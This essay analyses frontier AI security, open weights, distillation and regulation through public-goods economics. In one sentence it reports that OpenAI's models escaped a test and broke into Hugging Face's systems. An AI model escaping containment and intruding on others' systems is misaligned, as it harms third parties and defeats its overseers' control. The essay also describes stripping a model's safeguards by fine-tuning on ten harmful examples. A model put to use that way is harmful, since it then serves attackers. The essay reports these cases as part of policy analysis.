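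The companies have made broader promises. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 to "self-police", but they saw no real enforcement two months later. Shortly before the accord, Karpf (2026) argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry cannot restrain itself. Anthropic had compared its outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Joint defence therefore looks most promising for warnings and research, where members gain by taking part, and least promising for expensive precautions that mainly protect other people.

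### What regulators don't know

To set the right level of security, a regulator would need to know how much damage each weakness could cause and what it would cost to fix. Coyne and Leeson point out that much of this information comes from the companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the cost and playing down the damage. A private firm that misjudges its spending eventually sees the result in its profits, but a government agency has no such signal. Powell thought regulators would tend to demand too much security. One possible reason is that they get the blame for a breach while someone else pays to prevent it.

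Coyne and Leeson take the argument too far. They write that no outsider can calculate the best amount of security for society, so nobody can claim that the market supplies too little. By that reasoning, nobody can claim that the market supplies the right amount either, yet they also say that only the market can produce the right amount. A regulator can recognise that an unlocked server room has too little security without knowing the best amount.

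A more practical concern is that rules become outdated. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Shaping the AI Revolution*, recommends regulating conduct that the law has long prohibited, such as fraud and theft, rather than models, because the technology changes so quickly. Rules that apply only to models above a certain size have already become outdated, according to Ball. As the frontier advances, such a threshold covers more and more ordinary models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. It can also miss frontier models. Many of the earlier thresholds would have missed reasoning models, which were at the frontier but improve through extra training after the main run.

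The European Union's 2024 AI Act, for example, used a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. In November 2026 Sacks said leading models were using roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Better-written rules can solve part of this problem. Ball suggests regulating frontier companies as a whole, including their internal practices, because companies change more slowly than models. A security rule can also name the kind of attacker a company must stop, as RAND's security levels do, and let the company's engineers choose the methods. Officials would still have to judge whether those methods work, which takes expertise that the companies mostly have.

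### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something that industries seek and politicians supply. The state can do things for firms that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors, and in return the industry offers politicians votes and money. The industry usually wins because its firms are few enough to organise and each has a lot at stake, while each consumer loses too little to make fighting back worthwhile. Olson's theory of small groups therefore implies that an industry able to organise its own defence can also organise a lobby.

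One of Stigler's tests used American states' weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits tended to be looser in states where more farmers owned trucks, and where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete much. The limits seemed to reflect how strong the interests on each side were.

Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. If a security rule cost every AI developer $5 million a year, Anthropic's bill would be less than a thousandth of what it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. A typical startup, which spends about $55,000 a month in total according to a discussion published by Lawfare, could not afford it. An established company might therefore support the rule even if it did nothing for security.

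Sacks made this charge against Amodei in August 2026, accusing him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, replied that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei also answered that month, saying that equating regulation with capture was an oversimplification. In October Sacks criticised a bill that he said Anthropic had written. He is quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) as allowing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

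Amodei's November plan asks Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how quickly companies use AI to build better AI, and slow progress at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called this "regulatory capture". He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and are unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. But VandeHei and Allen add that AI safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them.

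That reply explains why a rule might cover small developers, but it doesn't show that they could afford to comply. A better answer is to exempt them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed rules only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developers also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The startup with $55,000 a month would be far below those limits. *Ninety-five theses on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that testing and disclosure add too little to the cost of a training run of more than $100 million to be a real barrier. Sacks's objection would still apply to companies that grow past the limits, unless Congress kept raising them.

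The November dispute is mainly about the safety of models, but the June proposal includes a security requirement. Frontier developers would have to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, and test their defences regularly. This would be expensive for Anthropic itself, while a small company without dangerous weights would be exempt. Rules against distillation deserve more suspicion under Stigler's theory, because they could protect established companies from cheaper competitors as well as from foreign spies. Whether a rule keeps out rivals who pose little risk matters more than why its supporters want it.

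### Paying for the harm afterwards

A government could make companies pay when their poor security harms others, instead of writing detailed rules. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would have a reason to prevent it, and could use its own knowledge to find the cheapest way to do so. Coyne and Leeson discuss this option, along with insurance and a market in permits for insecure computers, without endorsing any.

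In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that a company has little reason to worry about harm beyond the value of what it owns, because it can't pay more than that. Suppose a theft of model weights would cause $10 billion of harm to other people, and a security measure costing $40 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 2% to 1%. The measure would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, so it would be worth its cost to society.

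| Company's assets | Most it could pay in damages | Expected damages the measure saves it | Cost of the measure | Does it buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | $40 million | No |
| $4 billion | $4 billion | $40 million | $40 million | Breaks even |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $40 million | Yes |

Liability works well for the richest company in the table but badly for the poorest, even though a theft from either would do the same harm. Google and Microsoft could pay for very large losses, though not for a lost war. A young company might hold a dangerous model long before it had enough assets to pay for the harm a theft could cause.

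Compulsory insurance could correct the poorest company's incentives. A policy covering the full $10 billion would cost at least $200 million a year without the measure and $100 million with it, so the company would save $100 million in premiums by spending $40 million. For this to work, the insurer must be able to check the company's security and pay the claim, and the policy must cover attacks by states. Compulsory insurance is also a government mandate, although insurers would decide much of what it requires.

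Victims must also be able to sue. In an earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability works better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and that regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or can escape a lawsuit. AI companies know their own systems better than regulators do, but a hospital attacked with a stolen model may be unable to discover whose model it was or how the thief obtained it. Where regulators know less but companies might not pay for the harm, Shavell favoured using liability and regulation together.

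Ball proposes a compromise in which government-approved private organisations would certify AI developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, so they could try different standards, and the government would supervise them to discourage them from using lax standards to attract clients. Because the protection covers only misuse by customers, a developer could still be sued for letting someone steal its weights. Extending the protection to theft would attract more companies to the scheme but give them less reason to prevent theft.

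## The case for treating AI knowledge as a good to be shared

Supporters of sharing start from the same economics as supporters of government protection but reach the opposite conclusion. Knowledge is non-rival, so restricting access wastes the benefits others would have gained from using it. On this view, the state should pay for knowledge and help it spread. The economist Kenneth Arrow set out the reasoning in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

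### Rewarding invention and allowing its use

Arrow treated invention as the production of knowledge, which usually costs very little to pass on. If passing it on cost nothing, society would do best to give it to everyone free, but then nobody could earn back the cost of producing it. Inventors therefore make their money by restricting use through patents or secrecy, and to the extent that they succeed, Arrow wrote, "there is an underutilization of the information".

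Suppose it costs $60 million to discover a cheaper way of training AI models. Two large companies would each save $40 million by using it, and eight small ones would each save $5 million. The inventor sells licences at a single price.

| Arrangement | Who uses the method | Total savings | Cost of the research | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may copy it and nobody pays the inventor | Nobody, because nobody does the research | $0 | $0 | $0 |
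| The inventor charges $40 million | The two large companies | $80 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| The government pays for the research and publishes it | All ten companies | $120 million | $60 million | $60 million |

The inventor would not lower the price to $5 million, because ten licences would then bring in only $50 million. So the small companies go without a method that would cost nothing to give them. Public funding solves this problem, provided officials can tell beforehand which research is worth $60 million. Arrow thought this was very difficult to calculate, and that a government could probably do no better than judge by the returns on past research.

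Knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what a secret is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Using knowledge tends to reveal it, and employees take it to their next job. For these reasons, and because research is risky, Arrow expected private firms to do too little research, especially basic research, which serves mainly as a starting point for other researchers. He concluded that the government, or another body that doesn't need to make a profit, should finance research.

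Arrow considered leaks of existing knowledge an advantage because they bring society closer to free distribution. The economic loss from a leak is the research that companies give up because they expect more leaks.

Arrow also doubted that a dominant firm has the strongest reason to invent. Suppose a monopolist earns a profit of $100 million, and a cost-cutting invention would raise that to $130 million. The invention is worth only the extra $30 million to the monopolist, but an outside inventor who licensed it to competing firms could collect the whole $130 million if the cost saving were large enough. Frontier AI is not a monopoly, however, and Arrow allowed that a monopolist might find it easier to keep an invention's benefits. His argument is a reason to be wary of rules that shelter one or two leading firms, but it doesn't show that protecting secrets slows invention.

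Arrow did not consider harmful uses. Every new user of a heat-resistant metal, one of his examples, adds to the total benefit. But a model that finds flaws in software would also attract people who want to break into hospital computer systems, and society would be better off if they did not have it. The case for sharing AI knowledge therefore depends on whether the additional users do more good than harm.

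### Publishing the weights

The most direct way to share a model is to publish its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, although its developer may keep the training data and code secret. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the benefits. Open weights let researchers and firms with less money take part in AI development, and they reduce a few large developers' control of the market. They also help users keep data confidential. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own computers without sharing patients' records with the developer.

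Private companies already publish weights without public money. In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Stout points out that open-source software is the standard example of a public good that private suppliers provide. Linux, a free operating system, underlies Android and much of cloud computing, and companies make money from the products around it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had a more immediate reason to publish. Three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Once it published the weights, other firms could run the model for customers it could not serve.

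A company that gives its models away can stop doing so. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, note that Meta's licence for its Llama models lets it revoke permission to use them, and that nothing obliges it to release new ones.

### Public AI

Tan and colleagues also argue that downloaded weights are "inert" on their own, because a user needs chips and engineers to get anything out of a large model, and often has to train it further. These costs rise with use. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that a company's research costs stay the same however many customers it has, but the cost of running the model grows roughly in line with sales. Tan and colleagues compare the situation to a library where the books are free, but there are so many that readers have to hire a guide to find the one they need.

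Tan and colleagues also doubt that volunteers and universities can keep up. In May 2025 people were downloading one of Meta's smaller Llama models about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for OLMo 2, another non-profit model. They therefore want public money to pay for running and maintaining models as well as training them, and public institutions such as universities and national laboratories to host them. Sweden has already built a public model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish.

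Tan and colleagues answer the objection that public bodies are slow and prone to capture by pointing out that such bodies produced GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope. Those successes do not show how often public bodies fail. The proposal could also subsidise rich companies. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and other corporate developers would benefit if the public paid to run open models.

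Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the US government to own data centres, develop models and employ its own AI specialists, alongside private industry. They argue that companies neglect problems such as poverty and disease when solving them brings little profit, and that the private sector invests far too little in AI safety, which they consider a public good.

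They would regulate the private companies as the United States has regulated utilities. American law once stopped railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, because a railway that owned a coal company could overcharge rival coal companies or refuse to serve them. A similar rule for AI could prevent cloud companies from developing models. Anthropic would then no longer have to keep its models in its competitors' data centres.

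But public ownership does not require public access. Sitaraman and Pascal set aside the question of whether models should be open. If a superintelligent AI emerged, they would rather government staff encountered it first, in a closed and classified facility. Their public AI could be as secret as the government data centres that Nevo proposes. They think the government is generally good at guarding dangerous materials and secrets, and cite nuclear weapons and disease samples. The thefts of the F-35 plans and the personnel records count against that view.

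Public AI would also need far more money than the government was planning to spend when Sitaraman and Pascal wrote. They doubted that the $455 million requested for the Department of Energy's AI initiative would be enough. Anthropic spent roughly that much on computing every week in the second quarter of 2026.

### AI safety as a global public good

A narrower proposal is to share the knowledge that makes AI safe without necessarily sharing the most capable models. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers how well this works. A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits every country. If safer AI makes a worldwide catastrophe less likely, each country can free ride on the others' spending.

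Blomquist and colleagues find elements of a public good at three levels of safety work, with complications at each.

| Level | What developers and governments could share | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Evaluation tools, testing frameworks and safety protocols | Some of these also help make models more capable |
| Knowledge | Scientific understanding of AI and its risks | A few institutions and regions have most of the expertise needed to use it |
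| Institutional | Good practice in governance and plans for responding to incidents | The specialists and institutions needed to carry them out are scarce |

Work on AI is easiest to share when it does not make models more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues put tests, tools for detecting harmful content, shutdown mechanisms and access controls in this category. Access controls also protect models from theft, and a company can publish a good design for them without giving away the models they protect.

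Other safety work is harder to separate from work on building better models. A method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, including to a hostile army. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can help people supervise a system but also build a more dangerous one. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They suggest that trusted intermediaries could share the main principles while withholding sensitive technical details.

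They also see risks in calling safety a global public good. A few companies and states create most of the danger, and they may do less about it if safety becomes everyone's responsibility. Companies may also cut their safety research if others expect them to give away the results, which is the problem Arrow described. Developing countries may fear that safety requirements will hold back their economies. The term "public good" fits a lower risk of catastrophe better than it fits all the research, because developers can keep some of that research secret and may have good reason to.

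### What publication cannot undo

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it or close a customer's account, but it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. NTIA pointed out that people who have downloaded a model can share copies even if the original is taken offline, and that the developer cannot see how they use it. Any intelligence service or criminal group that would otherwise have had to steal the weights can also download them.

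Users can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Gomes (2026) defends open weights in *The Open-Weight Paradox* but accepts this point. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards by training it on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The experiment also worked on a closed model, through a service that lets OpenAI's customers retrain its models. OpenAI can monitor or withdraw that service, but nobody can withdraw published weights.

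NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the danger they add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. In 2024 it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later. It recommended that the government monitor how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. That delay gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model capable of finding them. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found the gap in cyber abilities had narrowed that year. NTIA also warned that the evidence needed to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

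Supporters of openness reply that if more people examine a model, they will find more of its flaws. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies argued in an open letter that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and that attackers can break into closed models too. *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* (杨, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, summarises their case.

Open models can also help defenders. That month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face responded using GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). Stout thinks that open models running locally may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices.

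The argument about finding flaws comes from open-source software, where it works partly because users want the repairs. People who run Linux have a reason to install security fixes, but someone who downloads a model to plan an attack doesn't want better safeguards. Openness therefore helps people secure the models they depend on, but it does little to stop deliberate misuse.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, responds differently, arguing that restricting open models without providing a supervised alternative pushes people towards unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can monitor them. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that year, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using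 prohibited AI tools.

Restrictions would also fall hardest on countries with little computing power. Gomes cites research that found that only 30 countries have public cloud centres offering the chips used for AI. Elsewhere, organisations often have to choose between running a small downloaded model and sending their data abroad.

Gomes shows that people get around restrictions, but not how many obey them. A ban could still make the world safer if a tenth of users continued in secret and the rest stopped. His examples concern chips and workplace rules rather than limits on publishing weights. Gomes himself concludes only that restrictions on their own may reduce what authorities can see more than they reduce the risk.

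Gomes proposes building checks into AI chips. The chips would record large training runs and provide regular proof of compliance with the rules, overseen by an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips already in use would escape most of these checks for years. The rules would also tie the most capable models to approved hardware to prevent unauthorised copying. For those models, his proposal would therefore remove much of the freedom that makes open weights attractive.

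### The American dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 led the US government to consider whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season ..." and raised the possibility of sanctions, as Stout recounts.

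Dean Ball, who proposed the private certification scheme and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had already started an argument about K3 on social media. He thought it was about as good as the best public models of early 2026 and did not believe distillation could explain its performance, according to a copy of his post on bubbles.town. But he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", because he expected them to discourage investment in better ones. He also warned that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". Ball personally supports open models, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

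Stout replies that a public good does not have to come from the state, as Linux shows. The public AI proposals also do not go as far as Ball fears, since Tan and colleagues, like Sitaraman and Pascal, want public systems to exist alongside private ones.

Stout argues that free models pose little threat to investment in frontier AI if customers will pay for frontier abilities, and that if customers switch to free models, those abilities were not worth the price. He accuses Ball of inconsistency for treating frontier models as valuable while expecting open-weight models to destroy the investment they need.

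Arrow's theory explains why both could be true. Customers might want the next frontier model very much but choose a free copy of the current one, leaving nobody to pay for the next. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because its contributors could build it gradually, whereas each frontier model needs an expensive training run. But Ball's prediction had not visibly come true by late 2026, when Anthropic was still planning to spend heavily on computing. Il Foglio's *The Chinese AI model and the real questions to ask* (2026) adds that openness could slow the concentration of capital in a few laboratories while speeding up the spread of knowledge.

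Stout's argument about security is more persuasive. The government accused Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's service and using export-controlled chips, neither of which required open weights. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Stout thinks Anthropic is in the best position to stop distillation because it can see new accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. He warns that restricting open models while tolerating weak defences would create moral hazard by shielding American companies from the competition their own security failures made possible. Even if companies' defences fail to deter rivals, the government could impose the penalties the Just Security article proposed without restricting what Americans download.

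Much of the American technology industry opposed broad restrictions. On 22 July, 179 start-ups signed a letter against banning Chinese open-weight models, and nearly half of those surveyed said their products relied directly on them, according to *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta followed two days later and had 133 signatories by 28 July. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic had not signed by that date. Many of the companies had commercial reasons for their positions. Start-ups save money by using free models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them.

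The government considered measures short of a ban, including limits on official purchases and warnings about cybersecurity, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Zhou expected narrower restrictions, support for American open-weight models and stronger technical defences. Anthropic had already stopped customers from editing a conversation's history, which made it harder for them to extract Claude's reasoning.

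## Which parts of advanced AI are public goods

"Advanced AI" is too broad to classify as a single good. A developer can keep a model's weights on a secure server, sell the model's answers to millions of people, and lose exclusive control of the method behind it when an engineer changes jobs. The weights, answers and methods therefore need separate tests for rivalry and excludability.

| Item | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep people out? | Verdict |
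|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | No | Yes, while they stay secret | Close to a club good |
| Published weights | No | Hardly at all | Public good, though some users do harm |
| Know-how that leaves with staff | The information, no; the engineer's time, yes | Partly | Between a club good and a public good |
| Paid access to a model | Only when the chips are busy | Yes, but distillation weakens this | Club good that becomes private when crowded |
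| Data centres | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| A country's technical lead | Not among its residents, but yes between countries | Not at home | Partly a public good at home, a loss to rivals |
| Lower risk that someone misuses a stolen model | No | No | Public good |

### Secret and published weights

Model weights are non-rival because copying them does not use them up, and they are excludable while they are secret. This makes them closest to a club good whose only members are the developer and perhaps a cloud company that runs the model on its behalf.

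Model weights are non-rival because a developer can still use its model after a competitor gets a copy. The developer loses the income from being the only one with the model, but a good is rival only if one person's use of it limits another's.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) deals with models that many participants train and run together, contributing computing power in return for a share of the income. They can charge for answers only while the full model stays secret from every participant. Anyone who obtains it can run it elsewhere without paying, and the group can no longer exclude anybody. A company that keeps all its weights in one place faces the same danger from a thief.

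A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up the ability to exclude others from using them, except where it can still enforce a licence. Published weights are therefore a public good in the technical sense, whether or not the public benefits from them. They can also cause harm, for example when someone uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital.

### Paid access and data centres

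Paid access to a model is a club good while the company selling it has spare capacity, and a private good once its chips are fully occupied. In both cases, the company can refuse anyone who doesn't pay. With spare capacity, one more customer makes no difference to the others, as with a film-streaming service. Once the chips are fully occupied, each new request slows or displaces someone else's. Moonshot reached that point with Kimi K3 and stopped taking new subscribers.

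Data centres are private goods. A chip that is training one company's model can't serve another company's customers at the same time, and its owner can keep others from using it. Blomquist and colleagues also classify computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as private goods, although they regard much of the knowledge these resources produce as close to a public good.

### Know-how that leaves with staff

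An engineer who moves to a competitor takes both information and skill. If the engineer explains a training method to new colleagues, both companies can use it. But the engineer's working hours are rival, because only one employer can have them at a time, and skill that nobody has managed to write down stays with the engineer.

When an employee takes a secret method to a new employer, the method remains a club good, now shared by two companies, because the new employer has as much reason as the old one to keep it secret. After enough departures, most of the industry may know the method, and the original owner can no longer stop others from using it. Publishing the method makes it a public good immediately.

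Even then, most of the gain goes to organisations that already have the chips, data and staff to use the method. *Black Box Absorption* (2025), a paper on how AI services may absorb their users' ideas, adds a fourth resource, ways of reaching customers.

### How distillation weakens exclusion

Distillation, or training a rival model on the answers a developer sells, can undermine a club good even when nobody breaks in. Every answer gives away a little of the model's capability, including to customers who may have paid full price.

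The film service has a similar problem when a subscriber records the films and hands out copies. It can keep non-subscribers off its website, but it can't easily control what a subscriber does after watching. Likewise, an AI developer can keep others from getting a model's weights but still fail to keep them from copying some of its abilities. If the competitor then publishes its distilled model, those abilities become available to everyone.

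Chinese organisations are using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which drew on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, also helps them offset American limits on their access to chips. The United States can keep chips from reaching China more easily than it can keep model outputs from getting there.

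Developers can strengthen exclusion again, but the restrictions can also affect honest customers. Zhou reports that Anthropic separated its models more strictly from one another and stopped customers from editing a conversation's history, which some may have had a good reason to do. To rule out distillation completely, a developer would have to stop selling answers. Distillation is also limited, since the competitor learns only what the answers reveal. Paid access therefore remains mostly excludable, though less so than one would expect from the lock on the server.

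### Protection from stolen models

Suppose a company's security stops a criminal gang from stealing a model and using it to attack hospitals. Every hospital is safer, and the company can't limit this protection to hospitals that pay for it. If another hospital opens, the existing ones are no less safe. The lower risk of misuse is therefore both non-excludable and non-rival, which makes it a stronger candidate for a public good than any part of the technology except published weights.

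The means of lowering that risk are mostly private goods. A guard at Anthropic's door can't also stand at Google's, and a firm that sells security software can refuse to supply it. National defence is similar. Tanks and soldiers can be in only one place at a time, but their deterrent effect covers everyone. Blomquist and colleagues likewise distinguish the benefit of AI safety to the world from the tools for supplying it. So not all security spending buys a public good. Some of it protects only the company's sales, and many measures protect both those sales and the public.

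Protection also becomes less public after a theft. The measures that protect everyone at once are mainly preventive. A company that knows how criminals are likely to use its stolen model can publish a warning or share it only within a club such as the Frontier Model Forum. Experts who repair a hospital's computers can work at only one hospital at a time.

Prevention depends on more than one company. The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods much as Varian classified city walls, and AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied Barrett's scheme to AI. Barrett says the security of nuclear materials depends on the weakest effort, and the same seems true of the security of dangerous models. If five companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can steal from the least secure one. Better security at the other four reduces the risk only if the thief would have tried them first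 or needs something that only they have.

Once anyone can download an open-weight model as dangerous as a secret one, keeping the secret one from criminals achieves little. The protection is therefore temporary, lasting only while secret models stay ahead of published ones in dangerous abilities.

### A national lead, and whose welfare counts

A country that leads in AI may be better able to deter an attack. All its residents share that benefit, and one person's safety doesn't reduce another's, so the military benefit of the lead is a public good within the country. The commercial benefit is less public because higher profits go to the leading companies' shareholders and higher pay goes to their staff, although taxes spread some of the gain.

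Between countries, a lead works differently because it is a comparison. If T is a country's level of technology, then A's lead over B and B's lead over A always add up to zero:

(T_A − T_B) + (T_B − T_A) = 0

Every step that widens country A's lead puts country B further behind, but both countries can benefit from the technology itself, for example through better medicines or safer software. A stolen or distilled model may therefore reduce one country's lead while increasing the total amount of useful technology in the world.

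Samuelson's rule adds up everyone's benefits but doesn't define "everyone." Whether a policy passes can depend on whose benefits we count, as two hypothetical measures show.

| | Cost to country A | Benefit to A's residents | Effect on people elsewhere | Net result for A | Net result for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a military AI system from a rival state | $1 billion | $3 billion | −$4 billion | $2 billion | −$2 billion |
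| Keeping a dangerous model from criminals | $5 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion | $2 billion |

A government that considers only its own residents will buy the first measure and refuse the second, though the world would be better off if it did the opposite. National governments will probably spend readily on preserving a lead and too little on protection that also benefits foreigners.

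In the dispute over distillation, each side has defended a national interest. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) treats China's gain as something for the United States to stop. In September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry responded to American accusations of "industrial-scale" distillation by saying that the practice is common and neutral and that American companies use it too. The ministry also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. A calculation of the whole world's gains and losses would include both the benefit to a Chinese patient whose doctor uses a cheaper distilled model and the loss of American research that companies abandon because they expect others to copy it.

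An American lead in AI may also protect the country's allies, and people almost everywhere would suffer if a reckless government obtained a model capable of serious attacks. Counting everyone's interests therefore doesn't automatically favour letting the technology spread. The lead's value to the world depends on what the leader and its rivals would do with the technology. AI Impacts worried that a government in control of superintelligent AI might keep the benefits for its own country, or even for its political allies. Preventing this would be a global public good that countries supply by holding back, as they do by not using nuclear weapons.

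Blomquist and colleagues note that states may also keep safety tools to themselves to preserve a lead, even when sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. A government can legitimately put its own citizens first, but someone who defends a policy on those grounds is claiming that it provides a national public good. They can't also claim that the policy benefits humanity without counting its effects abroad.

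### Language models as quasi-public goods

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, classify whole models instead of their parts. They call language models "quasi-public goods", meaning goods that are non-rival and partly excludable and have large effects on outsiders. Their Public Goods Index averages scores from 0 to 1 for non-rivalry, non-excludability and net externalities. Meta's Llama scores highest (0.767), followed by Alibaba's Qwen (0.633), Claude (0.537), Google's Gemini (0.520) and ChatGPT (0.383).

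Externalities don't belong in such an index, because they are not part of the definition of a public good. A dose of vaccine protects the patient's neighbours, but it is a private good, because only one person can have it and a clinic can refuse to give it. Including the neighbours' benefit in the score would make the dose look partly public. That benefit may still be a strong reason to subsidise the vaccine.

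The measure of rivalry has a more basic problem. Zhang and Zhang lower a model's score when it has many users, reasoning that users compete for capacity. This makes sense for ChatGPT, which has 1.6 billion monthly visits. But they treat Qwen's 40 million downloads the same way, even though people who download a model run it on their own or rented computers, so one download doesn't leave less for others.

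Qwen's score for user load also appears to be wrong. The paper gives it 0, but the formula that reproduces the other four models' scores would give about 0.98. Correcting this alone raises Qwen's index to about 0.80, above Llama's. Open-weight models still score higher than closed ones overall, which is unsurprising because openness makes up a third of the index.

Zhang and Zhang also scored OpenAI's models over time, and found that scores fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. They estimate that the best score for society is 0.65 to 0.75, and treat the gap as a measure of market failure. They don't show how they reached that range.

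Their mathematical argument that companies restrict access too much is also incomplete, because it assumes that restrictions raise prices and reduce the benefits to outsiders but leaves out the possibility that they also prevent misuse. Yet they rate both open-weight models as high-risk for misuse and all three closed models as low-risk. In their computer simulation of the market, subsidies for openness raised social welfare by only about 2.5%, while taxing companies for the harm they cause raised it by about 11%. These results depend on the behaviour that Zhang and Zhang programmed into the simulation, but they give little support to openness as a goal in itself.

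The history of OpenAI supports the paper's conclusion that a company's choices largely determine how public a model is. GPT-2's weights are available to anyone and GPT-4's are not, although both are files of numbers. An appendix labels OpenAI's strategy "Club Good", which is a better description than "quasi-public good" because it identifies excludability, the property that the company controls.

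### Vital goods, public goods and the role of the state

Being vital does not make AI a public good, and being a public good would not be enough to justify state action. People who want the government to protect AI sometimes assume otherwise.

A data centre isn't a public good just because hospitals and banks depend on it. Food is essential, but a loaf of bread is a private good, and in most countries private farms and shops supply most of what people eat. A firework display over a harbour is a public good, even though nobody needs it. Governments still inspect kitchens, because diners can't see bacteria, and help people who can't afford to eat. A government could have similar reasons to protect a data centre, but it would have to state them.

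Economists long used lighthouses as an example of a public good that the state should provide. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build a lighthouse for personal gain unless a compulsory levy paid for it, because ships at sea could not be made to pay a toll. Samuelson added that a lighthouse should not charge ships even if it could charge every one, because serving one more ship costs nothing and a toll might keep some ships away.

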